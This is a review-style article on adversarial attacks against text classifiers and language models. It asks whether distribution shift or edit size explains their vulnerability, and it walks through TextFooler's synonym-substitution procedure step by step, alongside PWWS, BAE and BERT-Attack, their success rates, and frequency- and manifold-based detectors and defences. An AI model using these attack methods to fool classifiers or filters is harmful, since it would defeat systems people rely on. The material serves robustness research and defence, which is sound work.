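# Distribution shift and edit size as explanations of adversarial vulnerability in language models

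## Adversarial text and two ways to measure how far it moves

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may label a review correctly, then reverse its answer when someone replaces one adjective with a near-synonym. Language models, which are neural networks that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text, have this weakness in many tasks, including classifying news, translating, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

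Some researchers attribute the weakness to distribution shift, a difference between the texts a model learned from and those it receives in use. On this view, the model handles the altered text badly because that text is unlike its training data. Others attribute the weakness to edit size, meaning how much of the text the alteration changed, or to the edit's effect on meaning. Distribution shift and edit size are both quantities, so in principle researchers can vary one while holding the other constant, but they must first define each.

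### The formal definition, and why text is awkward

Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, give the usual formal statement. Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the altered one. The attacker looks for the nearest input that receives a different label:

$$\min_{x'} \lVert x - x' \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x)=l,\; f(x')=l',\; l \neq l'$$

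This formula uses a small distance between inputs as a substitute for requiring that the correct answer stay the same. The substitute works well for photographs. A photograph is a grid of pixel values, so the distance between two of them is easy to compute, and a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a change too slight for a person to notice. Because pixel values are continuous, an attacker can also calculate which way to move each one to increase the model's error, and take steps as small as needed.

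Words are discrete, so no word lies a hundredth of the way from "impressed" to "stunning". An attacker can slightly change the numbers a model uses to represent a word, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word. There is also no obvious way to measure the distance between two sentences. Readers can see any ordinary change to a text, but Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that some attacks insert invisible characters or replace a letter with an identical-looking one from another alphabet.

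Attacks on text therefore replace the smallest possible distance with a constraint on what kind of change is allowed. In a common version, an automatic measure of similarity between $x$ and $x'$ must stay above a threshold:

$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \varepsilon$$

The constraint is only as good as the similarity measure. Suppose a model must decide whether "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat. Changing "a kid is running" to "a girl is running" is a tiny edit, but the model should change its answer, because the sentence about the red hat doesn't mention a girl.

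The edits range in size from single characters to whole sentences. Roth and colleagues illustrate them with the sentence "The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it!" A character edit changes "fantastic" to "f4ntastic". A word edit changes "movie" to "film", and a phrase edit changes "movie" to "cinematic experience". Sentence edits add a whole sentence to a passage or paraphrase an existing one.

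### A synonym substitution attack step by step

Much of the evidence comes from synonym substitution attacks, which are automatic searches that swap words for near-synonyms until the model's answer changes. One of the best known is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. The attacker doesn't need access to the inside of the model, only the label it predicts for each submitted text and its confidence in that label.

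1. Rank the words by importance. The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. If the deletion by itself flips the answer, the program adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the score. It then drops function words such as "the" and "when" from the list.
2. Propose synonyms for the highest-ranked word. The program takes up to 50 of the nearest words in a space of word representations built for finding synonyms, and keeps only those whose cosine similarity to the original (a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point the same way) is above 0.7.
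3. Filter the candidates. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the original. The program then places it in the sentence and compares the old and new versions with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Candidates below the similarity threshold drop out.
4. Test the survivors on the model. If any of them changes the answer, the program keeps the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowers confidence in the correct label the most and moves to the next word on the list.

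Changing three of the twelve words in one film review reversed the model's classification. The review described characters in "contrived situations" who were "totally" estranged from reality, and the edit replaced those words with "engineered circumstances" and "fully".

Jin and colleagues attacked models that were small by later standards. For classification they used a convolutional network, a recurrent network (an older design that reads a text word by word) and BERT, a pretrained model from 2018 whose base version has 110 million parameters. They trained each model on its task. On long IMDB film reviews, TextFooler reduced the recurrent network's accuracy from 89.8% to 0.3% while changing only 5.1% of the words on average.

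Researchers usually summarise such results as an attack success rate, the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attack finds a wrong answer. With accuracy $A_0$ before the attack and $A_1$ after it,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}$$

which for the recurrent network is $(89.8-0.3)/89.8$, or 99.7%. Inputs that the model already got wrong do not count, since the attack had nothing to do there.

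An attack's success rate depends on both the attack and the model. Roth and colleagues warn against comparing the rates of attacks that work under different constraints, because a looser constraint lets the search consider more candidate texts. For example, when Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity filter from their attack, BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. This raised the success rate from about 87% to 93%, even though the model was the same.

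The choice of model can matter more. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DA³*, report that TextFooler succeeded on 95.2% of the film-review sentences that BERT-base had classified correctly. The rate was 23.8% on Llama-2-7B, a general-purpose model with about sixty times as many parameters, which they prompted for an answer without further training. The comparison somewhat favors Llama because it tests whether adversarial texts carry over from one model to another. A new search against Llama itself might have found more failures.

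### Measuring the edit

The simplest measure of edit size is the share of words changed. Changing three words in a twelve-word text gives an edit size of 25%.

A more general measure is Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. It can be counted in words or characters. In "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", swapping "quick" for "swift" and "lazy" for "slow" gives a distance of two words. In a second example, the attacker swaps "quick" for "swift", deletes "lazy" and inserts "sleepy", and Roth and colleagues give the distance as three. By the definition above it is still two, because replacing "lazy" with "sleepy" is a single substitution.

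The choice of unit can reverse a comparison of edit sizes. Changing "fantastic" to "f4ntastic" alters one word and one character, whereas changing "movie" to "film" alters one word but has a character distance of five. It also matters whether changed words are measured by number or as a share of the text. Against the convolutional network, TextFooler changed 14.3% of the words in short film reviews, which average 20 words, and 3.5% of the words in IMDB reviews, which average 215. The edits to the short reviews were four times as large by share but smaller by number, at roughly three words against seven or eight.

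### Measuring the shift

Distribution shift is primarily a property of populations of texts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, write $\mathbb{P}_0$ for the distribution that produced the training data and $\tilde{\mathbb{P}}$ for the distribution that produces the new inputs. The inputs have shifted when $\mathbb{P}_0(\mathcal{X}) \neq \tilde{\mathbb{P}}(\mathcal{X})$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible inputs. A single text can only be more or less probable under a distribution, and it is called out-of-distribution if it would be improbable under the training distribution. Nobody can write down $\mathbb{P}_0$ for natural language, so every practical measure estimates that improbability indirectly. Four such measures recur in this literature.

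The most direct is n-gram frequency. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, so a 1-gram is a word and a 2-gram is a pair of neighbours. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, count how often each n-gram $g$ occurs in the training set, call that count $\phi(g)$, and average it over all the n-grams in a text. A text of $L$ words contains $N = L-n+1$ of them, so its n-gram frequency is

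$$\Phi_n(x) = \frac{\phi(g_1) + \phi(g_2) + \dots + \phi(g_N)}{N}$$

A substitution that lowers $\Phi_n$ moves the text towards rarer word combinations. Lu and colleagues report that most word-level adversarial examples lower $\Phi_n$. Computing it requires only counts from the training data, and it ignores anything beyond a window of $n$ words.

Perplexity covers longer context. A language model reads the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each token (a word or a piece of one) given everything before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

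$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, perplexity would be 50. Higher values mean more surprising text. Perplexity averages over tokens, whereas a sum of negative log-probabilities tends to grow with length even if every sentence is ordinary. *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) uses that sum as a baseline for detecting adversarial text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found the total probability of a text highly sensitive to its length and averaged over tokens for that reason.

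Averaging also makes perplexity less sensitive to a single odd token in a long review. Suppose a substitution makes one token a thousand times less probable and leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged. If perplexity starts at 50, it rises to about 77 in a text of 16 tokens, but to less than 52 in a text of 215 tokens.

Maximum softmax probability comes from the classifier under attack. A classifier ends by turning its scores for the possible labels into probabilities that sum to one, an operation called softmax, and the measure is the largest of them:

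$$\mathrm{MSP}(x) = \max_k \, p(y=k \mid x)$$

Low top confidence, meaning that the model gives no class a high probability, suggests that an input is unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on some of the topics in collections of news stories and newsgroup posts, left out the others, and found that top confidence helped to distinguish the omitted topics from the ones used in training.

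Unlike word counts, however, maximum softmax probability is circular as evidence about the cause of adversarial failure. TextFooler selects substitutes that lower the model's confidence in the correct label, and it stops at the first change that flips the prediction. Many of its outputs will therefore leave the model nearly undecided, whether or not they resemble the training data.

Mahalanobis distance looks inside the model. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, describe the procedure for models that summarise and translate. As a network processes a text, its final layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. Averaging these gives one vector $z$ for the whole text. One does this for many training texts, computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (which records how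 widely the vectors spread in each direction and how the directions vary together), and scores a new text by

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Wang and colleagues take the square root, which leaves the ranking of texts unchanged. The matrix in the middle distinguishes this score from ordinary distance. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers, and the training texts vary independently in two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 in one and 1 in the other. A text five units from the mean along the wide direction gets an unremarkable score of $(5/10)^2 = 0.25$, while a text five units away along the narrow direction scores 25. As Ren and colleagues point out, the score equals, up to a constant and a scale factor, the negative log-probability of $z$ under a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the training vectors. Mahalanobis distance therefore also estimates improbability,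 but of the model's internal representation rather than of the words.

These measures can disagree, and they are not always based on the same training data. Word counts and Mahalanobis distance typically use the task's training data, while perplexity may come from a model trained on a much broader collection of text.

### One substitution, measured both ways

Lu and colleagues give an example on which the two measures disagree. In a 16-word review, the reviewer doubts that "even very small children will be impressed by this tired retread". The attack changes "impressed" to "stunning". The new sentence is clumsy, but a reader would still take the review as negative.

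Edit size can be measured in words or characters. Replacing "impressed" with "stunning" changes one of the text's sixteen words, or 6.25%. The Levenshtein distance between the two words is nine, which is 10% of the text's 90 characters, including spaces.

The shift depends on whether one counts words or pairs. "Impressed" occurs 6 times in the training set and "stunning" 22 times, so the attack put in a more common word. Averaged over the sixteen words of the review,

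$$\Delta\Phi_1 = \frac{22-6}{16} = +1$$

The substitution also destroyed two word pairs, "be impressed" and "impressed by", one of which occurred once in the training set and the other four times. The pairs that took their place, "be stunning" and "stunning by", never occurred. There are fifteen pairs in the review, so

$$\Delta\Phi_2 = \frac{(0-1)+(0-4)}{15} \approx -0.33$$

The edit moved the text closer to the training data when measured by single words, but further away when measured by pairs of neighbouring words. This case would therefore count as evidence against distribution shift in a test based only on rare words, and as evidence for it in a test based on neighbouring pairs. The counts are also small enough that a slightly different training set could have changed them.

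### What each hypothesis predicts

Li and colleagues treat adversarial examples as one kind of distribution shift, because altering texts from $\mathbb{P}_0$ produces a new distribution close to the old one. Any systematic edit counts as a shift under this definition, so it is trivially true that models fail under shift. The hypothesis is therefore testable only as a claim about the size of the shift.

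If $e$ is the size of an edit and $s$ is how far it moves the text from the training distribution, by whichever measure is chosen, then both hypotheses are claims about the probability $\Pr(\text{wrong answer} \mid e, s)$.

- If distribution shift explains failure, the probability should rise with $s$ while $e$ stays fixed. Among edits that change one word in sixteen, those that create rarer word pairs, or raise perplexity or Mahalanobis distance more, should cause more errors.
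- If edit size explains failure, the probability should rise with $e$ while $s$ stays fixed. Among altered texts that have moved equally far from the training data, those with four changed words should cause more errors than those with one.

Distribution shift and edit size could both contribute to errors, but they can't each be the full explanation. If shift alone explained the errors, the number of changed words should make no difference once $s$ is fixed, and if edit size alone did, $s$ should make no difference once $e$ is fixed. If two edits had the same $e$ and $s$ but caused errors at different rates, that would suggest that something else, such as meaning, also matters.

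Ordinary attack results are a poor test of either prediction, for two reasons. First, the two quantities tend to rise together. A substitution in the middle of a text replaces two word pairs, five scattered substitutions replace ten, and most of the new pairs are likely to be rarer than the old. Second, an attack like TextFooler keeps editing until it succeeds, so the search determines the edit size, not the experimenter. On short film reviews, TextFooler changed 16.7% of the words when it attacked BERT and 14.3% when it attacked the convolutional network, yet BERT kept more of its accuracy, 11.5% against 2.8%. Larger edits went with fewer failures across these two models, probably because BERT was harder to fool and the search had to go on for longer.

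One experiment by Jin and colleagues comes closer to a controlled comparison. They replaced randomly chosen words instead of those ranked most important, while keeping the share of changed words and the method of picking synonyms the same. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews fell to 68.3% with random selection and to 11.5% with the ranking. The corresponding figures were 80.8% and 12.5% on news topics, and 59.2% and 4.0% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy differed greatly even though edit size was the same, which rules out the strict form of the edit-size hypothesis for this model and this attack. The experiment does not show that distribution shift caused the difference, because the ranking picks out the words on which the model's answer most depends, and Jin and colleagues did not report how far either set of edits moved the texts from the training data.

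## The case for distribution shift from word frequency

Word frequencies in any language are very uneven. By Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common word occurs about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Most words are therefore rare, and pairs and longer sequences of words follow a similar pattern. A classifier's training data contain some word pairs thousands of times and most possible pairs never.

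Lu and colleagues base a linguistic version of the distribution-shift explanation on this imbalance. They argue that people read rare phrases without much trouble, but neural networks learn poorly from few examples. A model's answers should therefore be least stable on sequences that were rare in its training data, and an attack that tries synonyms until one works should tend to end on such sequences.

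### How often attacks lower frequency

To test this, Lu and colleagues ran six word-substitution attacks on a convolutional network, a recurrent network and BERT, using 1,000 test examples drawn from IMDB film reviews and from AG News, a collection of news items that models sort by topic. Some of the attacks take synonyms from dictionaries of related words, and others from spaces of word representations. Some swap one word at a time, while others keep a population of altered texts and combine the most promising. One uses the model's internal gradients, and the rest use only its outputs. Because the attacks differ in these ways, a tendency common to all six is unlikely to come from a quirk of one method.

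For each adversarial example, Lu and colleagues compared average n-gram frequency before and after the attack. The table gives their results, averaged over attacks, models and datasets. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Length of sequence | Frequency fell | No change | Frequency rose | Fell, as a share of those that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 91.3% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 92.0% |
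| 2 words | 93.5% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 96.0% |
| 3 words | 87.3% | 10.6% | 2.2% | 97.6% |
| 4 words | 72.6% | 26.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

Lu and colleagues consider word pairs the most informative sequence length because the share of examples with falling frequency is highest there. In almost all the cases where frequency didn't change, neither the old sequence nor the new one occurred in the training set. Without those cases, the share that fell keeps rising with length. We would expect this from almost any edit, since a new four-word sequence is very unlikely to be in the training set, so at least some of the fall is a by-product of editing.

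A second experiment comes closer to a causal test. For each IMDB test review, Lu and colleagues used random substitutions to make one version with lower n-gram frequency and another with higher n-gram frequency, without searching for substitutions that would fool the model. The convolutional network was about as confident in the correct answer on the higher-frequency versions as on the original reviews, but less confident and less accurate on the lower-frequency versions.

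This is the best evidence in the paper that rarity itself does harm, because the experimenters chose the edits by word frequency, not by whether they fooled the model. But they don't report how many words each version changed, and rare synonyms may also fit the context less well than common ones. For example, a thesaurus lists "odoriferous" under "sweet", but the word doesn't make sense as a description of a comedy.

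### Training on rarer wording

If models fail because they have seen too little rare wording, training them on more of it should help. Lu and colleagues tested this by modifying an existing form of adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately difficult versions of its training texts. The existing method replaces each word's representation with a weighted mixture of its synonyms' representations, using the gradient to give more weight to synonyms that increase the model's error. Lu and colleagues instead gave more weight to synonyms that lowered n-gram frequency, without using the model's error.

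Accuracy under attack, averaged over three attacks and three models, was 10.7% on IMDB without any defence and 68.2% with gradient-based training. Training guided by single-word frequency gave 67.8%, and training guided by word pairs gave 69.3%. On AG News, the undefended models averaged 59.1%. Gradient-based training raised this to 86.1%, slightly above the 85.5% from pair-based training. In some cases, the frequency-based method also reduced accuracy on unaltered text less. The convolutional network classified 88.7% of unaltered IMDB reviews correctly after standard training, 83.8% after gradient-based training and 87.6% after pair-based training.

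A method that uses no information about the model's errors protects it as well as one built around them. Lu and colleagues also found that gradient-based training increased the frequency of rare sequences in the training examples, so the two methods may work in much the same way.

But both methods also train the model to treat synonyms as interchangeable, and that alone might explain why they work. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) added random synonym swaps, chosen without regard to frequency, to BERT's training. TextFooler's success rate on Yelp reviews fell from 90.5% to 29.8%. They concluded that attacks search for texts outside the training distribution. Their result supports distribution shift in general, but it weakens the case that word frequency is the kind of shift that matters.

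In another experiment, Lu and colleagues added frequency-lowering variants of each text to the AG News training set and varied the length of the n-gram. Protection against one attack was best for word pairs and declined for longer sequences. They explain that most substitutions lower the frequency of long sequences, so choosing by frequency becomes little different from choosing at random. The advantage of pairs suggests that choosing by frequency gives some protection beyond that of random substitution. The same explanation applies, to a lesser degree, to pairs and single words.

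### Detection by swapping rare words for common ones

Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues had earlier found the same tendency in single words (*Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, 2020). They attacked a convolutional network, a recurrent network and RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter relative of BERT with more thorough pretraining. For every attack, model and dataset they tested, the substitutes were on average rarer in the training set than the words they replaced.

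One of their attacks, PWWS, takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet and, for each word, picks the one that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. On IMDB reviews, the mean natural logarithm of word frequency was 6.9 for the words that PWWS replaced and 4.4 for their substitutes. This is roughly like replacing a word that occurs 1,000 times in the training set with one that occurs 80 times.

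Mozes and colleagues built a detector on this difference:

1. Find every word in the text whose training-set frequency is below a threshold.
2. Replace each with its most frequent near-synonym, if that is more common than the word itself.
3. Run the model on both versions. If confidence in the original prediction falls by more than a set amount, flag the text as adversarial.

In one case, PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy", and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive to negative. When the detector restored "smart" and "sweet", the prediction returned to positive with 99.9% confidence.

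Detection performance is usually reported as an F1 score, which combines the share of adversarial texts that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. On IMDB with RoBERTa, the highest score was 91.4%, against a simple baseline attack, and the score against PWWS was 82.3%. Replacing the rare words also raised RoBERTa's accuracy on texts altered by PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021) reports a compatible result for a defence that swaps words before classifying a text. BERT was more accurate under attack when the defence took word frequency into account in choosing which words to swap.

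Recovery of this kind does not establish that rarity caused the error. The swap often restores the original word, as it did with "smart" and "sweet", and undoing an edit brings back the right answer whatever made the edit work. Detection does show that many attacks measurably change the frequency of the words in a text.

Word frequency is a less reliable sign of some successful attacks than of others. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, tested the frequency-based detector using the area under the curve, a measure on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. With BERT on IMDB, the detector scored 90.8 against PWWS, 87.1 against TextFooler, 78.4 against a version of TextFooler with stricter similarity requirements, and 70.9 against BAE, which uses a language model to find words that fit the context. Yoo and colleagues attribute the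 lower scores to the detector's reliance on rare words.

### The base-rate problem

Most synonyms of a common word are rarer than the word itself. If a word had ten synonyms and nine were rarer, a search that ignored frequency would still pick a rarer word 90% of the time. Finding that frequency falls in 91.3% of adversarial examples therefore means little unless we know how often it falls in edits that do not fool the model.

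Bayes' theorem makes this precise. The frequency explanation is a claim about how much more likely a wrong answer is when an edit lowers frequency than when it raises it. That ratio is

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fell})}{\Pr(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rose})} = \frac{\Pr(\text{fell} \mid \text{wrong})}{\Pr(\text{rose} \mid \text{wrong})} \div \frac{\Pr(\text{fell})}{\Pr(\text{rose})}$$

The first fraction on the right comes from adversarial examples. For word pairs it is 93.5/3.9, or about 24. The second fraction describes all the edits the attack might have made. If those edits also lower pair frequency 24 times as often as they raise it, the ratio on the left is 1 and frequency makes no difference. If they lower it only four times as often as they raise it, an edit that lowers frequency is six times as likely to produce an error as one that raises it.

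Mozes and colleagues ran two baseline attacks that pick words at random. The random baseline replaces each chosen word with a random WordNet synonym, while the prioritized baseline uses the synonym that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer. The table gives their results for RoBERTa on IMDB, where the model's accuracy on the full, unaltered test set was 93.4%.

| Attack | Mean log frequency, replaced words | Mean log frequency, substitutes | Accuracy under attack |
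|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 87.3% |
| Prioritized | 7.6 | 3.6 | 41.5% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 41.0% |

Random substitution lowered word frequency more than PWWS did, by 4.2 log units against 2.5, yet it left RoBERTa with more than twice the accuracy. If PWWS worked by lowering word frequency, random substitution should have reduced accuracy more.

Replacing fewer words is unlikely to be the reason random substitution did less damage. According to the paper's appendix, Mozes and colleagues let the random and prioritized attacks replace up to 20% of the words in a text, and set no limit for PWWS because it replaced few words anyway. They do not, however, give the average number of replacements for each attack.

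Comparing the two baselines shows that synonyms of about the same rarity differ greatly in how much they reduce accuracy, and that a search finds the harmful ones. Both baselines replace randomly chosen words, use the same dictionary and have the same 20% limit, and their substitutes are almost equally rare. Accuracy was 87.3% with random synonyms and 41.5% with synonyms prioritized by the model's confidence. The pattern was the same for the convolutional network. Log frequency fell from 7.6 to 3.5 with random synonyms and to 3.3 with prioritized ones, while accuracy was 73.0% and 14.0% respectively.

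The comparison is incomplete because it counts only single words. Lu and colleagues found word pairs more informative, but Mozes and colleagues did not measure them. A synonym chosen at random, without regard to the words next to it, seems at least as likely to create an unfamiliar pair as one chosen by a search, but this is a guess.

Random substitution also lowered accuracy compared with the full test set, by about 6 points for RoBERTa, 13 for the convolutional network and 18 for the recurrent network. Rare words may explain some of this drop, but some probably comes from synonyms with the wrong sense, so these figures are better read as a rough upper limit on the effect of rarity than as an estimate of it.

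Mozes and colleagues also tried the direct remedy of restricting attacks to substitutes as frequent as the original word. In preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures, the attacks became much weaker, as the frequency explanation predicts. However, the restriction also left the attacks with fewer candidates, which would weaken any search. A fair control would be to remove the same number of candidates at random and check whether the attacks weakened as much. Mozes and colleagues left the question for future work.

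### Substitutes chosen by people

Human attackers provide another check, since they choose replacements from their own vocabulary and not from a list of mostly rare words. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recruited 43 crowdworkers to fool a RoBERTa sentiment classifier. The workers could replace single words in IMDB reviews but not add or delete any, and they saw the model's new prediction after every change. They were told to keep each review grammatical and preserve its meaning.

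Workers changed the model's classification of 48.8% of 170 reviews, against 99.4% for TextFooler on the same texts. One review described a film with big stars as "one of the dullest movies" the writer had ever seen. A worker changed "dullest" to "simplest" and "boggles the mind" to "amazes the mind". None of the new words is rare, but the model classified the edited review as positive. Independent readers still rated it as clearly negative, and almost as natural as the original.

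*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) measured the frequency of the substitutes in these texts, keeping only the examples whose sentiment other readers judged unchanged. In successful human examples, the substitutes were on average 0.5 log units rarer than the words they replaced, or about 1.6 times as rare. For TextFooler the difference was 2.5 log units, or about 12 times as rare. The human difference was small compared with the variation between words, with an effect size of 0.1 against 0.8 for TextFooler (0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large).

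Edits can therefore fool this model without a large fall in word frequency. But only 58% of the successful human edits preserved the review's sentiment, which leaves a small sample of fewer than fifty valid examples. Even among these, the replacements include pairs such as "best" and "worst", so some of the edits may have worked by muddying the meaning rather than by exposing a weakness in the model.

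The same study bears more directly on the base-rate problem when it compares attempts that fooled the model with attempts that did not. For an attack that uses a genetic search, log frequency fell by 1.4 in successful attempts and 1.5 in failed ones. For BAE, it fell by 1.9 and 2.0. Across all the attacks, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin found no significant relation between success and the size of the fall. This suggests that once an attack is using rare words, even rarer ones don't help it further. The comparison can't show that rarity is harmless, because both groups consist mostly of rare substitutes.

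### Tests on large language models

The models in these experiments had at most about 125 million parameters, and each was trained on a single task. Large language models were trained on far more text, so a word that is rare in a set of film reviews may not be rare in their training data. Work from 2025 and 2026 has tested whether rare wording still causes errors in these larger models. The tests don't involve an attacker, so they measure the average effect of rare wording rather than the worst case a search could find.

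*Adam's Law* (Lu, Z.L. and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the n-gram study, reports the result that most favours the frequency explanation. The team had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each school mathematics problem twenty times, ten times in common words and ten times in uncommon ones, and kept the versions with the highest and lowest average word frequency. Three annotators had to agree that both versions meant the same as the original. On the 738 pairs that passed, accuracy rose from 63.6% with the rarer wording to 71.5% with the more common wording for DeepSeek-V3, from 60.7% to 68.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 80.5% to 88.8% for Llama-3.3-70B. The gap was smaller on common-sense questions, at about 2 points.

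Here the experimenters chose texts by frequency, not by whether the model failed on them, which avoids the base-rate problem. But the texts differed in more than frequency. The instructions were to use "less common, more complex words", and the rarer versions of the mathematics problems were about two school grades harder by a standard readability formula. The number of changed words also varied freely.

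The team partly controlled for sentence complexity in a translation experiment. Among 144 pairs of sentences with equally deep grammatical structure, translations of the more common wording still scored 4.8 points higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. BLEU may be unreliable here because the references translate the original sentences, so an accurate translation of an oddly worded paraphrase could overlap less with the reference than a translation of a plainly worded one.

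Grammar tests allow tighter control. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on pairs of sentences that differ in how they use a particular word, and grouped the words by how often they occurred in the models' training text. Models scored much lower on rare words than on frequent ones. Their scores on syntactic patterns depended less on word frequency, possibly because models often split a word into pieces and can recognise an ending such as the plural "-s" even on a rare word.

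In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) ran a larger test. They generated pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, for 67 kinds of English construction, and filled each construction with common, rare or very rare words. A typical common word occurs about eleven times per million words of English, and a typical very rare word about once in 14 million. A model is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

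White and Arase tested seven models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Every model assigned much lower probabilities to sentences with very rare words, yet accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. They also looked at pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. The share of these pairs that never occur in a large corpus of American English rose from 17.7% in the common set to 86.3% in the very rare set. This resembles the shift described by the word-pair version of the frequency explanation, but it is far larger than in any synonym attack, and it barely changed the average score.

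Some losses were much larger than the average. When White and Arase asked the models directly whether a sentence was acceptable, accuracy on one type of passive sentence fell by 15 points. Judging these sentences requires knowledge of the individual verb: "weren't readjusted" is possible and "weren't flounced" is not, because "readjust" takes an object and "flounce" normally doesn't. Rare words made little difference, and sometimes helped, on constructions whose grammar is visible in the sentence, such as subject-verb agreement.

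Rare words also made the task harder for people. White and Arase gave three native speakers a sample that included constructions on which the models had declined. On those constructions, the speakers' correct choices fell from 97.7% with common words to 87.7% with very rare ones, and the share of cases they could not decide rose from 15.6% to 32.5%. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers gave the intended answer, the models' decline shrank from 6.7 points to 4.2. So some of the apparent effect of rarity on the models comes from sentences that competent readers can't judge reliably either, and a model's error on such a sentence would not count as an adversarial failure.

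## The case for distribution shift from internal representations

A text can be unusual in ways that word counts don't detect. An altered review may contain only common words and common word pairs, yet produce a pattern of activity inside the model that no training text produced. Some researchers therefore look for distribution shift in the model's internal representations.

### The off-manifold conjecture

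BERT represents a text as a list of 768 numbers, or a point in 768-dimensional space. Natural texts occupy only a small part of that space, just as all cities lie on the Earth's surface even though space is three-dimensional. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and a representation away from it is off-manifold.

According to the off-manifold conjecture, first proposed for images, adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold of natural data. In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) describe how changing words pushes a text's representation away from the natural region and, if the push is strong enough, across the boundary between two of the classifier's answers. Errors are plausible outside the natural region because the classifier learned only from natural texts, which did little to determine where the boundary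 lies elsewhere.

The conjecture could explain a result that word frequency can't. Mozes and colleagues found that random synonym swaps introduced rarer words than the PWWS attack did, but did much less damage to RoBERTa. If the conjecture is right, the random swaps should have left the representation close to the natural region despite the rarer words.

### Measuring the gap

Nguyen and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, a pretrained model of similar size. They first trained each model to classify IMDB film reviews, and then measured how far a text's representation lies from the natural region:

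1. Collect representations. The classifier turns each natural review into a single vector $t$, the one from which it computes its answer.
2. Approximate the region. A generator network learns to produce artificial vectors that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Earlier work had found that text representations form separate clusters, so the generator $G$ takes two inputs: a code $c$ that selects a cluster and a random vector $z$ that selects a position within it.
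3. Project the new text. Another network predicts which cluster $c_t$ the text belongs to. The program then samples many values of $z$ and keeps the one, $z^*$, whose generated vector lies closest to $t$.
4. Measure the gap between the text's vector and its projection $\hat{t}$:

$$\hat{t} = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad d_G(t) = \lVert t - \hat{t} \rVert_2$$

Nguyen and Luu computed this distance for three versions of each test review: the original, one altered by BERT-Attack, and one with random synonym swaps. BERT-Attack works much like TextFooler but chooses replacements from BERT's predictions of which words fit the context. For all three classifiers, the adversarial versions were clearly further from the natural region than the originals, while the randomly altered versions were almost exactly as close to it as the originals. The paper plots the distributions but doesn't quantify the gap.

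The two altered groups had the same edit size only on average. Nguyen and Luu set the rate of random swaps to the average share of words that BERT-Attack changed, so an individual review may have had more changes in one version than in the other. These mismatches are unlikely to produce such a consistent difference, so the result is good evidence that the number of changed words doesn't by itself determine how far the representation moves. It is less clear what does, because BERT-Attack's replacements fit the context but need not be synonyms, and they may also have changed the meaning of the reviews more than the random swaps did.

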